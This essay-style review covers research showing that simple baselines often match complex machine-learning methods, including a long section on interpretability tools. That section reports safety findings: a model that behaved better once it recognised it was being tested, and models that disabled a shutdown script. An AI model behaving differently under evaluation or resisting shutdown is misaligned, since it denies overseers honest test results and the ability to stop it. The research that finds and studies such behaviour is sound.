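This table compares the method's rewards with those of a strong competing method on each task. The competing methods' scores are approximate. PPO, SAC and TRPO are reinforcement learning methods that use neural networks.

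| Task | Simulator steps | Random search | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 120 (TRPO) |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 (PPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 (PPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 (SAC) |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | 3,500 (PPO) |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 (SAC) |

The title's word "competitive" is fair, but the abstract's claim to match the state of the art is harder to reconcile with the HalfCheetah result, where SAC earned more than twice the reward. The comparison also has a tuning problem, because Mania and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from graphs in other papers and chose the settings for their own method using the same three seeds they reported.

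They then ran 100 new random seeds for every task, which researchers testing the competing methods hadn't done. Random search succeeded about 70% of the time on each task except Walker2d, where it succeeded about 20% of the time. Running this many seeds was practical because the fastest competing method needed at least 15 times as much computation. Half of the humanoid runs reached the target reward within 21 minutes on one 48-processor machine.

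The experiments also exposed a weakness in the benchmark. The humanoid earns a bonus of 5 points for every time step in which it doesn't fall, so it can earn almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. Earlier researchers had counted 2,500 or 5,280 points as solving the task. Mania and colleagues set the threshold at 6,000, and they removed the bonus during training because it led their method to find policies that made the humanoid stand still.

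Random search with linear policies was a very good test of the benchmark and of the claims people based on it, but it did not become the field's main method. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) used it to imitate demonstrations and got competitive results on some MuJoCo tasks, but not on Ant or the humanoid within a reasonable training time. PPO later became a standard way to train chatbots on human preferences, where the policy is a language model with billions of parameters.

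### Thirteen years of metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn images into lists of numbers so that similar images end up close together. A shop can use it to find products that resemble a customer's photo. The classic contrastive loss, from 2006, penalises matching pairs that are far apart and non-matching pairs that are close. The triplet loss requires only that an image be closer to a match than to a non-match, by some margin. Papers that proposed newer losses often reported scores more than double those of the contrastive loss.

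In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined where reported gains in metric learning came from. One widely cited paper had used a newer network than its competitors. On a benchmark of bird photos, that network scored 48.7% before any metric learning, compared with 41.1% for the older one. Most papers also used the test data to choose their settings and decide when to stop training.

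The baselines were weak too. Some of the low scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images. For a batch of 32 images, that would be 16 of the 496 pairs, or about 3%. The paper also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Later papers mostly copied its scores.

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, plus one variant, with the same network and image processing. For each loss, they ran 50 rounds of automatic tuning on separate validation data, then trained ten times with the best settings. The contrastive loss, from 2006, came first on bird images, finding a correct match 68.1% of the time. On car images it scored 81.8%, while the best newer loss scored 85.5%. On product images it scored 73.1%, and the best newer loss scored 76.2%.

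Musgrave and colleagues described the trend from 2006 to 2019 as a relatively flat line. It is flat compared with the published claims, but the gains of three or four points on the cars and products datasets are real, because the margins of error were mostly about half a point or less.

The test setup also affected the ranking. FastAP, a loss function from 2019, was the weakest method on the bird images with batches of 32, but it caught up with the others with batches of 256. Even when an audit tests every method with the same settings, those settings will suit some methods better than others.

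*Hotel Recognition via Latent Image Embedding* (2021) cites the audit's finding and returns to the classic losses. It proposes adding the contrastive and triplet losses together, which takes no extra computation.

### Straight lines against Transformers in forecasting

Transformers did so well on text that researchers adapted them to forecasting, for example to predict electricity use several days ahead. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared five of these systems with a model they called "embarrassingly simple". Given the last L values of a series, it predicts the next T values as X̂ = WX, where W is a T × L table of weights. Each predicted value is a weighted sum of past values, and the model uses the same weights for every variable in the dataset. One variant first subtracts the trend, and another first subtracts the most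 recent value.

On nine standard datasets, the linear models usually had 20% to 50% lower squared error than the best Transformer. For forecasts of electricity use 96 hours ahead, the linear models' error was 0.140, compared with 0.193 for the best Transformer. On one dataset of electrical transformer temperatures, the results were nearly tied, at 0.374 and 0.376.

Zeng and colleagues suspected that the earlier comparisons had mixed up the effect of the Transformer architecture with the effect of a different forecasting method. The older baselines predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in, so errors accumulated, while the Transformers predicted the whole period at once. The linear model also predicts the whole period at once, without the Transformers' other machinery, and it outperformed them. Most of the Transformers also failed to improve when given a longer history,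 even though the design's main attraction is handling long sequences.

On the exchange-rate dataset, repeating the last known value had about 45% less error than the best Transformer and matched the best linear model at 96 and 336 days ahead, which is a reason for caution about the benchmarks themselves. Zeng and colleagues limited their conclusion to existing benchmarks and proposed the linear model only as a baseline. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) attributes the linear models' success to periodicity. A linear map can learn a repeating pattern very well, but it generally does poorly on signals that don't repeat, or on several variables that repeat at different rates.

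Transformers later overtook the linear models, partly because their designs became more like the baseline. PatchTST, which Yuqi Nie and colleagues published in 2023, takes short stretches of a series as input instead of single points. Like the linear model, it treats each variable separately and uses the same weights for all of them. It beat the linear models on most of the same benchmarks. Researchers then pretrained forecasters, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, on huge collections of series. These can forecast a new series with no further training, whereas a linear model needs enough history from the series to fit its weights.

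Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run open forecasting competitions since 1982, in which entrants predict values that the organisers hold back. Simple methods did well in the early rounds. In the 1982 competition, which used 1,001 time series, exponential smoothing (an average that gives recent values more weight) did about as well as far more sophisticated statistical methods. The Theta method won in 2000, and other statisticians later showed that it was exponential smoothing with a steady drift added.

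The 2018 round had 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network, which was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three simple smoothing methods. All six entries that used only machine learning lost to that benchmark. In 2020 the task was to forecast sales at Walmart, and machine learning won outright. The leading teams mostly used large collections of decision trees that learned from many products at once. The winner beat the best simple benchmark by about 22%, but more than nine in ten of the roughly 5,500 teams failed to beat it.

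The complex methods won when they had thousands of related time series to learn from and, in 2020, data on prices and calendar events as well. Even then, a typical team would have done better with exponential smoothing.

### Faster optimizers for language models

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for pretraining language models. Many papers have proposed replacements, and most claimed to reach the same loss with 50% to 70% as much training.

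*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that one popular AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Changing only its learning rate, the size of each step, made training a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. That speedup is as large as most of those other papers had claimed for new optimizers.

Researchers tuned AdamW and ten alternative optimizers equally. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time and kept any change that helped, until they reached a local optimum. They did the full search for models of up to about 500 million parameters and extrapolated the settings for models of 1.2 billion.

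The largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times, and at 1.2 billion parameters it was only about 1.1 times. At that size, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten other benchmarks, and models trained with Muon, a popular newer optimizer, averaged 67.0%. But on smaller models, the fastest optimizers were consistently about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. These optimizers all multiply the gradients by matrices, while AdamW rescales each number separately.

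In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) soon disputed that the speedup shrinks as models grow. They derived rules for how each optimizer's settings should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

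Small tuning errors matter a lot because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated compute. Settings that are slightly wrong for a large model could therefore erase a real speedup or create a false one.

Training length also affects how optimizers compare. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) trained models of up to 253 million parameters on as much as 256 times the usual amount of data, retuning the learning rate each time. Muon's advantage over AdamW stayed roughly constant. ADANA, an optimizer that uses an increasingly long stretch of past gradients as training goes on, started behind Muon and eventually passed it.

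The audits found that the claims of a twofold speedup came largely from weak baselines, but they still differ on whether the true speedup for a model of about a billion parameters is closer to 1.1 or 1.4 times. Muon is newer than AdamW but also fairly simple, so this isn't quite a contest between simple and complex methods. Wen and colleagues found that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning as models grew, compared with four settings for AdamW. Some developers have adopted Muon before the question is settled, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of it.

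### Small tools in software engineering

Software engineers often need to choose among thousands of configurations of a program when testing each one is slow. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, describe EZR, a toolkit of under 1,000 lines of Python for this kind of problem. Its optimizer, about 80 lines long, tests a few configurations, builds a small model of which ones look promising, and uses the model to pick the next one to test. Across 124 tasks, it got 85% to 95% of the way to the best known result with fewer than 100 tests.

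Menzies and colleagues also compared search methods on 20 tasks chosen at random from the collection. Simulated annealing, with its default settings from 1983, matched or beat more elaborate local search methods. A 30-line text filter for finding relevant research papers did as well as an established tool on three of four collections of papers, with about a third as many labelled examples. On the fourth, the filter improved faster than the tool at first but never found as many relevant papers.

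An earlier study of the same collection, *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025), helps explain these results. It found that several simple methods, including picking configurations at random, got over 90% of the way to the best known result after a few dozen tests and performed as well as leading optimizers. With 50 random picks, the chance that at least one is in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, so a more complex method can't add much if a top-5% result is good enough.

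This makes the tasks a poor test of complex methods, but it is useful to an engineer who has such a task. Ganguly and Menzies suggest checking how spread out the data are before relying on a simple method. In one dataset of 10,000 rows, they divided the space of possibilities into 4,096 cells and found data in only about 100 of them. If the data fill many more cells, they recommend against using their own methods. Menzies and colleagues also exclude text generation, vision and speech from their conclusions.

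In *"Bad Smells" in Software Analytics Papers* (2018), Menzies and Shepperd had already listed "not tuning" and "not exploring simplicity" among 12 warning signs in research papers. The advice does not seem to have spread far. Ganguly and Menzies cite a survey of 229 software engineering papers on large language models. Only 5% of those papers compared their results with a simpler approach.

### How often complex methods fail such tests

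The 5% in that survey is a rate of checking, and we can't infer from it how many of the other papers would have failed a check. None of the audits gives a failure rate for machine learning as a whole, because the auditors did not pick their targets at random. People usually start an audit because a result looks suspicious, and an audit that confirms the original claim is harder to publish. Musgrave and colleagues list earlier papers that exposed similar problems in image classification, network pruning, information retrieval, recommender systems and image generation, and researchers have since found weak baselines in interpretability and in AI systems that evolve code.

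Some of the auditors sampled at random, but they sampled datasets or tasks rather than papers. Hand's ten datasets give some evidence of how well linear classifiers do on the kind of data people collected at the time. To estimate how many published gains are real, someone would have to draw papers at random and rerun each one's experiments against a well-tuned baseline, which would be extremely expensive for large language models.

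An audit can refute a particular claim. If a tuned LSTM beats a newer design on the same data with the same number of parameters, the published evidence for the newer design was wrong, even if such cases are rare. The idea behind the design may still be good. For example, a one-layer linear model beat Transformers in 2022, but a better Transformer was ahead within about a year.

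## Interpretability research and the rule of trying the simplest method first

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. From 2023, many interpretability researchers worked on sparse autoencoders, which they hoped would simplify the field by turning a model's internal numbers into a readable list of concepts. In 2025, researchers found that much simpler baselines did better on most of the practical tasks they tried.

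Researchers who saw simplicity as a sign of progress had good reason to back sparse autoencoders, because one general tool would replace many specialized ones and everyone would have a clear metric to improve. But following the rule of trying the simplest method first would have meant starting with simpler tools and comparing everything else with them.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

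Each layer of a language model turns every token of a text into a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of these lists. If the text is about baseball, the activations point further along a "baseball" direction.

A linear probe is a way to find such a direction. A researcher collects texts that involve a concept and texts that don't, records the activation h for each, and fits a vector w so that the weighted sum h·w is high for the first group and low for the second. To do this, the researcher can use the formula 1/(1 + e^(−h·w)) to turn the sum into a probability that the text involves the concept, then minimise the same loss as in pretraining, with the correct label in place of the correct next token.

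A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that is used to change what the model writes. The simplest way to compute one, w, is to take the average activation on texts with a concept and subtract the average on texts without it. Adding a multiple of w to the activations h, which gives h + αw, pushes the model's output towards the concept, and subtracting it pushes the output away.

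For both tools, somebody has to name the concept first and supply examples. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of learned directions, called features, from a dictionary much larger than the activation itself. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, which gives a list z, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

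‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and individual features would not have to be interpretable. One autoencoder in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has about 114 of its 131,000 features active at a time. To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate it and ask what the texts have in common.

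Whether dictionary learning counts as a simple method depends on the task. For finding concepts in general, it resembles pretraining in having one objective and no hand-picked concepts. But someone who only wants to detect the concept of baseball has to train a huge dictionary, label its entries and find the right one, whereas a probe requires fitting only one vector.

### A year of improving reconstruction

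In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Researchers, including this team, were producing new designs quickly. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight published between October 2023 and December 2024. Researchers judged the designs largely by reconstruction error at a given number of active features.

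That measure took little compute and was precise enough to register small gains. An error of zero would have been wonderful but looked unrealistic, and nobody knew how a lower error above zero related to anything people wanted to do. Researchers also had no list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a Google DeepMind team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed faster by measuring itself on practical tasks.

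### Detecting harmful requests

The team eventually chose a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts that ask for help with something harmful, and reported the results in March 2025. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included harmful requests disguised in ways that had not appeared in training.

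The researchers expected autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one built from thousands of raw numbers.

The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

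Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probes' scores fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so the reconstructions had lost some useful information.

The baseline scored 0.999, which left autoencoders almost no room to do better. Autoencoder features also helped the researchers notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other giveaways before training the probe. They suspect they could have found the problem in other ways. They could not tell whether their autoencoders were poor or whether "harmful intent" isn't a combination of a few basic concepts.

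### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit autoencoders badly. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their check wasn't fully independent, because Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, was the senior author.

They imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary methods and picks whichever does best on validation data. Then they added autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's test scores improved. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding the probes gave no meaningful average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. When some training labels were wrong, they compared an autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary one and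 again found no benefit.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoders on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline could produce such a result. When every method used only the last token of the text, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the autoencoder probes could use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, while the baseline still used only the last token, they won on 19.6%. A better baseline, which learned which tokens to use, reduced that to 8.7%.

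A feature with a sensible label can also be narrower than the label suggests. One feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on their French translations. It responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one.

Of the eight designs compared, newer ones did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. This was the most awkward result for the work of 2024. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor stand-in for the tasks people care about. It acknowledges that probing is also a stand-in, since it is only one possible use of a dictionary, and even a perfect dictionary might help with it only a little.

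### Steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails completely on one scores zero. They also measured how well each method detects concepts:

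| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting, or asking the model in words, worked best by a wide margin. According to the paper's subtitle, "even simple baselines" outperform autoencoders, which is true of prompting and of the difference of averages. The exception is the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the autoencoder, so a direction that reveals a concept isn't necessarily a good one for steering. Among the methods that steer with a single direction, the best was a new one trained jointly for detection and steering, which scored 0.543.

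The automatic labels account for much of the autoencoder's poor detection score. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels contributed to the autoencoders' poor results.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up with better labels, matching features to the topic tags that people put on their posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several of the sites, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, though prompting still worked better.

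This corrects the 2025 result, but by less than it first appears. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't rerun LoRA on the new topics. Prompting also did better on those topics, perhaps because the labels were simpler. The 50 best matches show what well-chosen features can do, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from a general list. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for use in a finished product.

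### The simplest thing that works

After the March 2025 results, Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, and in December it published a general approach to interpretability research. Under this approach, a project should have a "North Star", a long-term goal such as stopping models from behaving differently when they detect a test. Because the goal usually concerns future systems, researchers also need a proxy task that they can measure on current ones. They should then attempt the task by "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest method first.

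Under this rule, researchers start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and add complexity only after these have failed. The rule is close to Holte's "simplicity first", but speed is an additional reason to follow it, since a method that takes an hour to try gives more insight per hour than a slower one. Each added layer of complexity also brings another setting to tune and more places for bugs, which cause the most trouble on the largest models.

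Google DeepMind summarises the rule as "using the simplest thing that works, not about using simple things". A very complex method would be welcome if it verifiably helped with an important task. Whether a method counts as simple also depends on what a laboratory has already built. For example, looking up a model's features takes little effort once somebody has trained an autoencoder for it.

Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the scores partly measured that ability. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The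 Google DeepMind researchers would have predicted in 2024 that autoencoders would help steer abstract concepts like this one.

The vector might also have contained concepts that cause bad behaviour directly, which would confound the result. Google DeepMind thought this was unlikely.

In the other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning, which suggested it was confused because it had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model complied every time, and they stopped there without examining its activations.

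In follow-up work by Palisade, another research group, some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation fits Gemini but may not fit other models. Google DeepMind also picked both examples to illustrate its case, which it says is really based on lessons from many projects.

### Objections to working on near-term tasks

A proxy task can stop measuring progress toward the goal, as reconstruction error did. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning. It would do very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. The team recommends repeatedly asking how someone could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and changing the task when that happens. This works if researchers can see the mismatch, which is harder when the goal concerns future systems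 that nobody can test yet.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues more sharply that researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". But a task can measure understanding, so researchers can do both. In one study that Google DeepMind cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The shutdown study also tested understanding, on a small scale, because the researchers' explanation predicted what changing the prompt would do.

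The more serious objection is that researchers who need results on today's tasks might collect many useful tricks and never reach the theory that would make the tricks unnecessary. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post wrote that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had developed them.

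The Google DeepMind researchers accept that this might be true. They disagree about how much curiosity-driven work there should be, but want part of the field to continue it. They also admit that they have given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. But they think too many researchers already favour basic science because they enjoy it. They recommend limiting open exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the finding. They give no figures for how many researchers work on each kind of problem, and concede that it is hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

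Newton's example is a reason not to choose projects by their foreseeable benefits. It is a much weaker reason not to ask for predictions that could fail, since Newton's mechanics produced many of those about planets and tides long before it had much practical use. The autoencoder work of 2024 produced few such predictions, though two weeks is a very short time to find one.

Lindsey's practice is more exploratory than the approach that Google DeepMind built around the Sonnet audit. As Google DeepMind describes it, Lindsey's team takes an interesting question and plays with it, using whatever tools are available, until the researchers understand it. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check, but not much help during the work. In another project that Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they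 found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They could then test whether strengthening that direction made the model more robust.

The Sonnet team was also curious about what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't reveal the hidden behaviour. If the researchers had aimed only to suppress those mentions, they could have ended their search too early. If they had instead chosen vectors because they produced bad behaviour, the 8% would have meant very little.

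So the audit is good evidence for trying simple methods but rather weak evidence for choosing a proxy task at the start. Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where interesting things are easy to find. It doubts that most researchers can count on either.

### Evidence from 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a tool for reading activations. One language model describes an activation in English, and a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. The tool is much more elaborate than a probe, and its training minimizes reconstruction error, the measure that Google DeepMind regretted relying on.

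*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with the tool nevertheless beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. They found the model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the tool.

This result partly supports both sides. An ambitious general tool proved useful after the disappointments of 2025, so abandoning such work would have been a mistake. But the evidence that it is useful comes from Anthropic's test on a hidden-goal task, the kind of task Google DeepMind had recommended, and not from the accuracy of the reconstructions. The agents still failed most of the time. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns that the English descriptions can contain false claims, so an auditor has to confirm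 them by other means.

Sparse autoencoders are still used, but in a smaller role. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an outside summary of the field, describes researchers as having abandoned the hope of one true technique. But in June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called autoencoders a valuable tool and presented a new variant. Google DeepMind also continues to recommend them for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

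The case against judging autoencoders by reconstruction error became stronger in November. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined autoencoders for ten language models. In some of these models, a few enormous values put nearly all the variation in the activations along a single direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance, and an autoencoder can reconstruct it almost perfectly. The remaining 0.1% contains most of what a researcher would want to read, and the autoencoder fails to reconstruct 33% of it. Because that error is less than 0.04% of the total variance, the autoencoder appears to explain 99.96%.

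The distortion varies a lot between models. In Gemma Scope 2, a newer set of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, the error outside the main direction was only about twice the reported error, so this flaw alone can't explain the weak results of 2025.

Delisle and Tan found the problem by studying autoencoders for their own sake, and their correction is very simple. They remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. This cut the remaining error by about a third for Qwen and by less than 5% for the other models they tested. It also made the most important features much more repeatable. Before the correction, an average of only 3 of the 50 most important features in the badly affected models had a match when the researchers trained again from a different random start. Afterwards, at least 73% had one. Across the whole dictionary, though, between a third and a little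 over half of the features still failed to reappear, which is some evidence against the idea that they are the model's real concepts.

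## How a research field gets stuck on a complex design

During 2024, interpretability researchers improved sparse autoencoders by making a series of modest changes to one basic design. Most research works this way because a small change to a working system is relatively easy to test. But this approach can leave a field stuck at a complicated local optimum when a much simpler design would do better.

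### Counting the local optima

The NK model, from biology, gives "local optimum" an exact meaning. According to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025), Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed it in the late 1980s to study evolution when the effect of one gene depends on others. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) applied it to antibodies, which improve one mutation at a time.

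The model describes a system with N parts, each in state 0 or state 1. For a machine learning system, 1 could mean that the system includes a part and 0 that it doesn't. Each part makes a contribution w that depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts. Those K + 1 states have 2^(K+1) combinations, and the model gives each combination a random number between 0 and 1. The score of the whole system is the average contribution:

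W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

Two designs are neighbours if they differ in exactly one part. A local optimum, or peak, is a design that scores higher than all N of its neighbours.

If K is 0, the best state for each part doesn't depend on the others, so there is only one peak. A researcher who starts anywhere and keeps every change that helps will reach it.

If K is N − 1, changing one part gives every part a new random contribution, so neighbouring designs have independent random scores. A design is a peak if it scores higher than all N of its neighbours, which has probability 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), as Durrett and Limic (2003) explain in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*. For ten parts, that is 1,024/11, or about 93.

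Peaks multiply quickly between these extremes too. In simulations with 16 parts, Kauffman and Weinberger found an average of 26 peaks when K was 2, 184 when K was 4 and 1,109 when K was 8. They also simulated climbs from random starting points in systems with 96 parts:

| Other parts each part depends on | Average score at the peak | Average number of improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 48.8 |
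| 2 | 0.71 | 45.2 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 27.7 |
| 48 | 0.61 | 8.9 |
| All | 0.58 | 5.1 |

When every part of a design depends on every other part, the climb ends after about five improvements, at a score not far above the 0.5 that a random design averages. But the best results came with a few dependencies rather than none, because parts that interact can also combine well. The model is therefore a reason to avoid dense interactions, but not all interactions. It also assigns each part's contribution at random, and nobody has measured K, the number of other parts each part depends on, for a real machine learning system.

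Whether a field is stuck also depends on how many parts researchers are willing to change at once. A ten-part system has 10 designs one change away and another 45 two changes away. In the fully random case, the expected number of designs that beat all 55 of these alternatives is 1,024/56, or about 18. Allowing up to three changes reduces that number to about 6, but a researcher may have to test as many as 175 alternatives to find out whether the current design is one of them.

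### A tuned system with three parts

Here are invented scores for a baseline with three optional parts, A, B and C:

| Parts included | Code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 74 |
| A | 100 | 85 |
| B | 010 | 72 |
| C | 001 | 73 |
| A and B | 110 | 76 |
| A and C | 101 | 75 |
| B and C | 011 | 77 |
| A, B and C | 111 | 80 |

Suppose a field has settled on a system with three parts, A, B and C, that scores 80. Removing only A lowers the score by 3 points, removing only B by 5 and removing only C by 4. A leave-one-out ablation would therefore make all three parts look necessary. Someone who suspects that the system is too complicated might remove all three, get 74, and conclude that together they add 6 points.

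Yet the baseline with A alone scores 85. A researcher who removes one part at a time from the full system has to remove B or C and accept a score of 75 or 76 before removing the other, and few people would continue after that first result.

Holte advised starting from the bare system, which works better here because A is the only addition that helps. But that isn't always enough. Kauffman and Weinberger give a three-part example in which the full system (111) scores 0.70, the bare system (000) scores 0.47, and the first part alone (100) scores 0.83. Adding only the third part to the bare system also helps slightly (0.50). A researcher who accepts that improvement will then add the second part (0.53) and the first (0.70), and end up stuck on the full system. Trying each of the three additions separately before choosing one would have led straight to 0.83.

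In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, the management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied the same model to companies. When the landscape has many peaks, a company's form at its founding has a lasting effect because it influences which peak the company finds. Tightly coupled organisations also fail more often when their environment changes.

### Why tuned parts resist replacement

In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the same problem in working machine learning systems as "changing anything changes everything". A model mixes its inputs, so if one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. Adding an input or adjusting a setting can have the same effect.

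Suppose a program predicts house prices from estate agents' listings, which exaggerate floor area by 10%. The program has learned a price per square metre that is too low by about the same proportion, so its predictions are fine. If someone then supplies the correct floor areas, every prediction comes out too low, and using the better data seems like a mistake.

Retraining the program fixes this, but it doesn't fix the parts that people set by hand, such as a rule that flags any house predicted to sell below a certain price, or another team's program that takes the predictions as input. The more of these there are, the more work it takes to test a replacement fairly. The same problem arises in disputes over optimizers. Muon's advantage over AdamW quickly disappeared when its settings followed the wrong rules, so a researcher who swapped optimizers and kept the old settings could easily have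 concluded that Muon was no better.

When published comparisons neglect to tune the baseline, they favor the new method. Testing a replacement part in a system that people have used and adjusted for years has the opposite bias, because all the tuning has gone into the existing part.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix released about 100 million customer film ratings and offered $1 million to whoever could predict further ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) calls the contest "an invaluable contribution to the research community".

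The score was the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical error in stars. As *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains, predicting three stars when the customer gave four counts as an error of 1. Cinematch's error was about 0.95, so winning required an error of about 0.857.

A team from AT&T Labs called BellKor won the first annual progress prize in 2007 by blending 107 sets of predictions. The blend was a linear regression, so each final prediction was a weighted sum:

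prediction = b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b₁₀₇p₁₀₇

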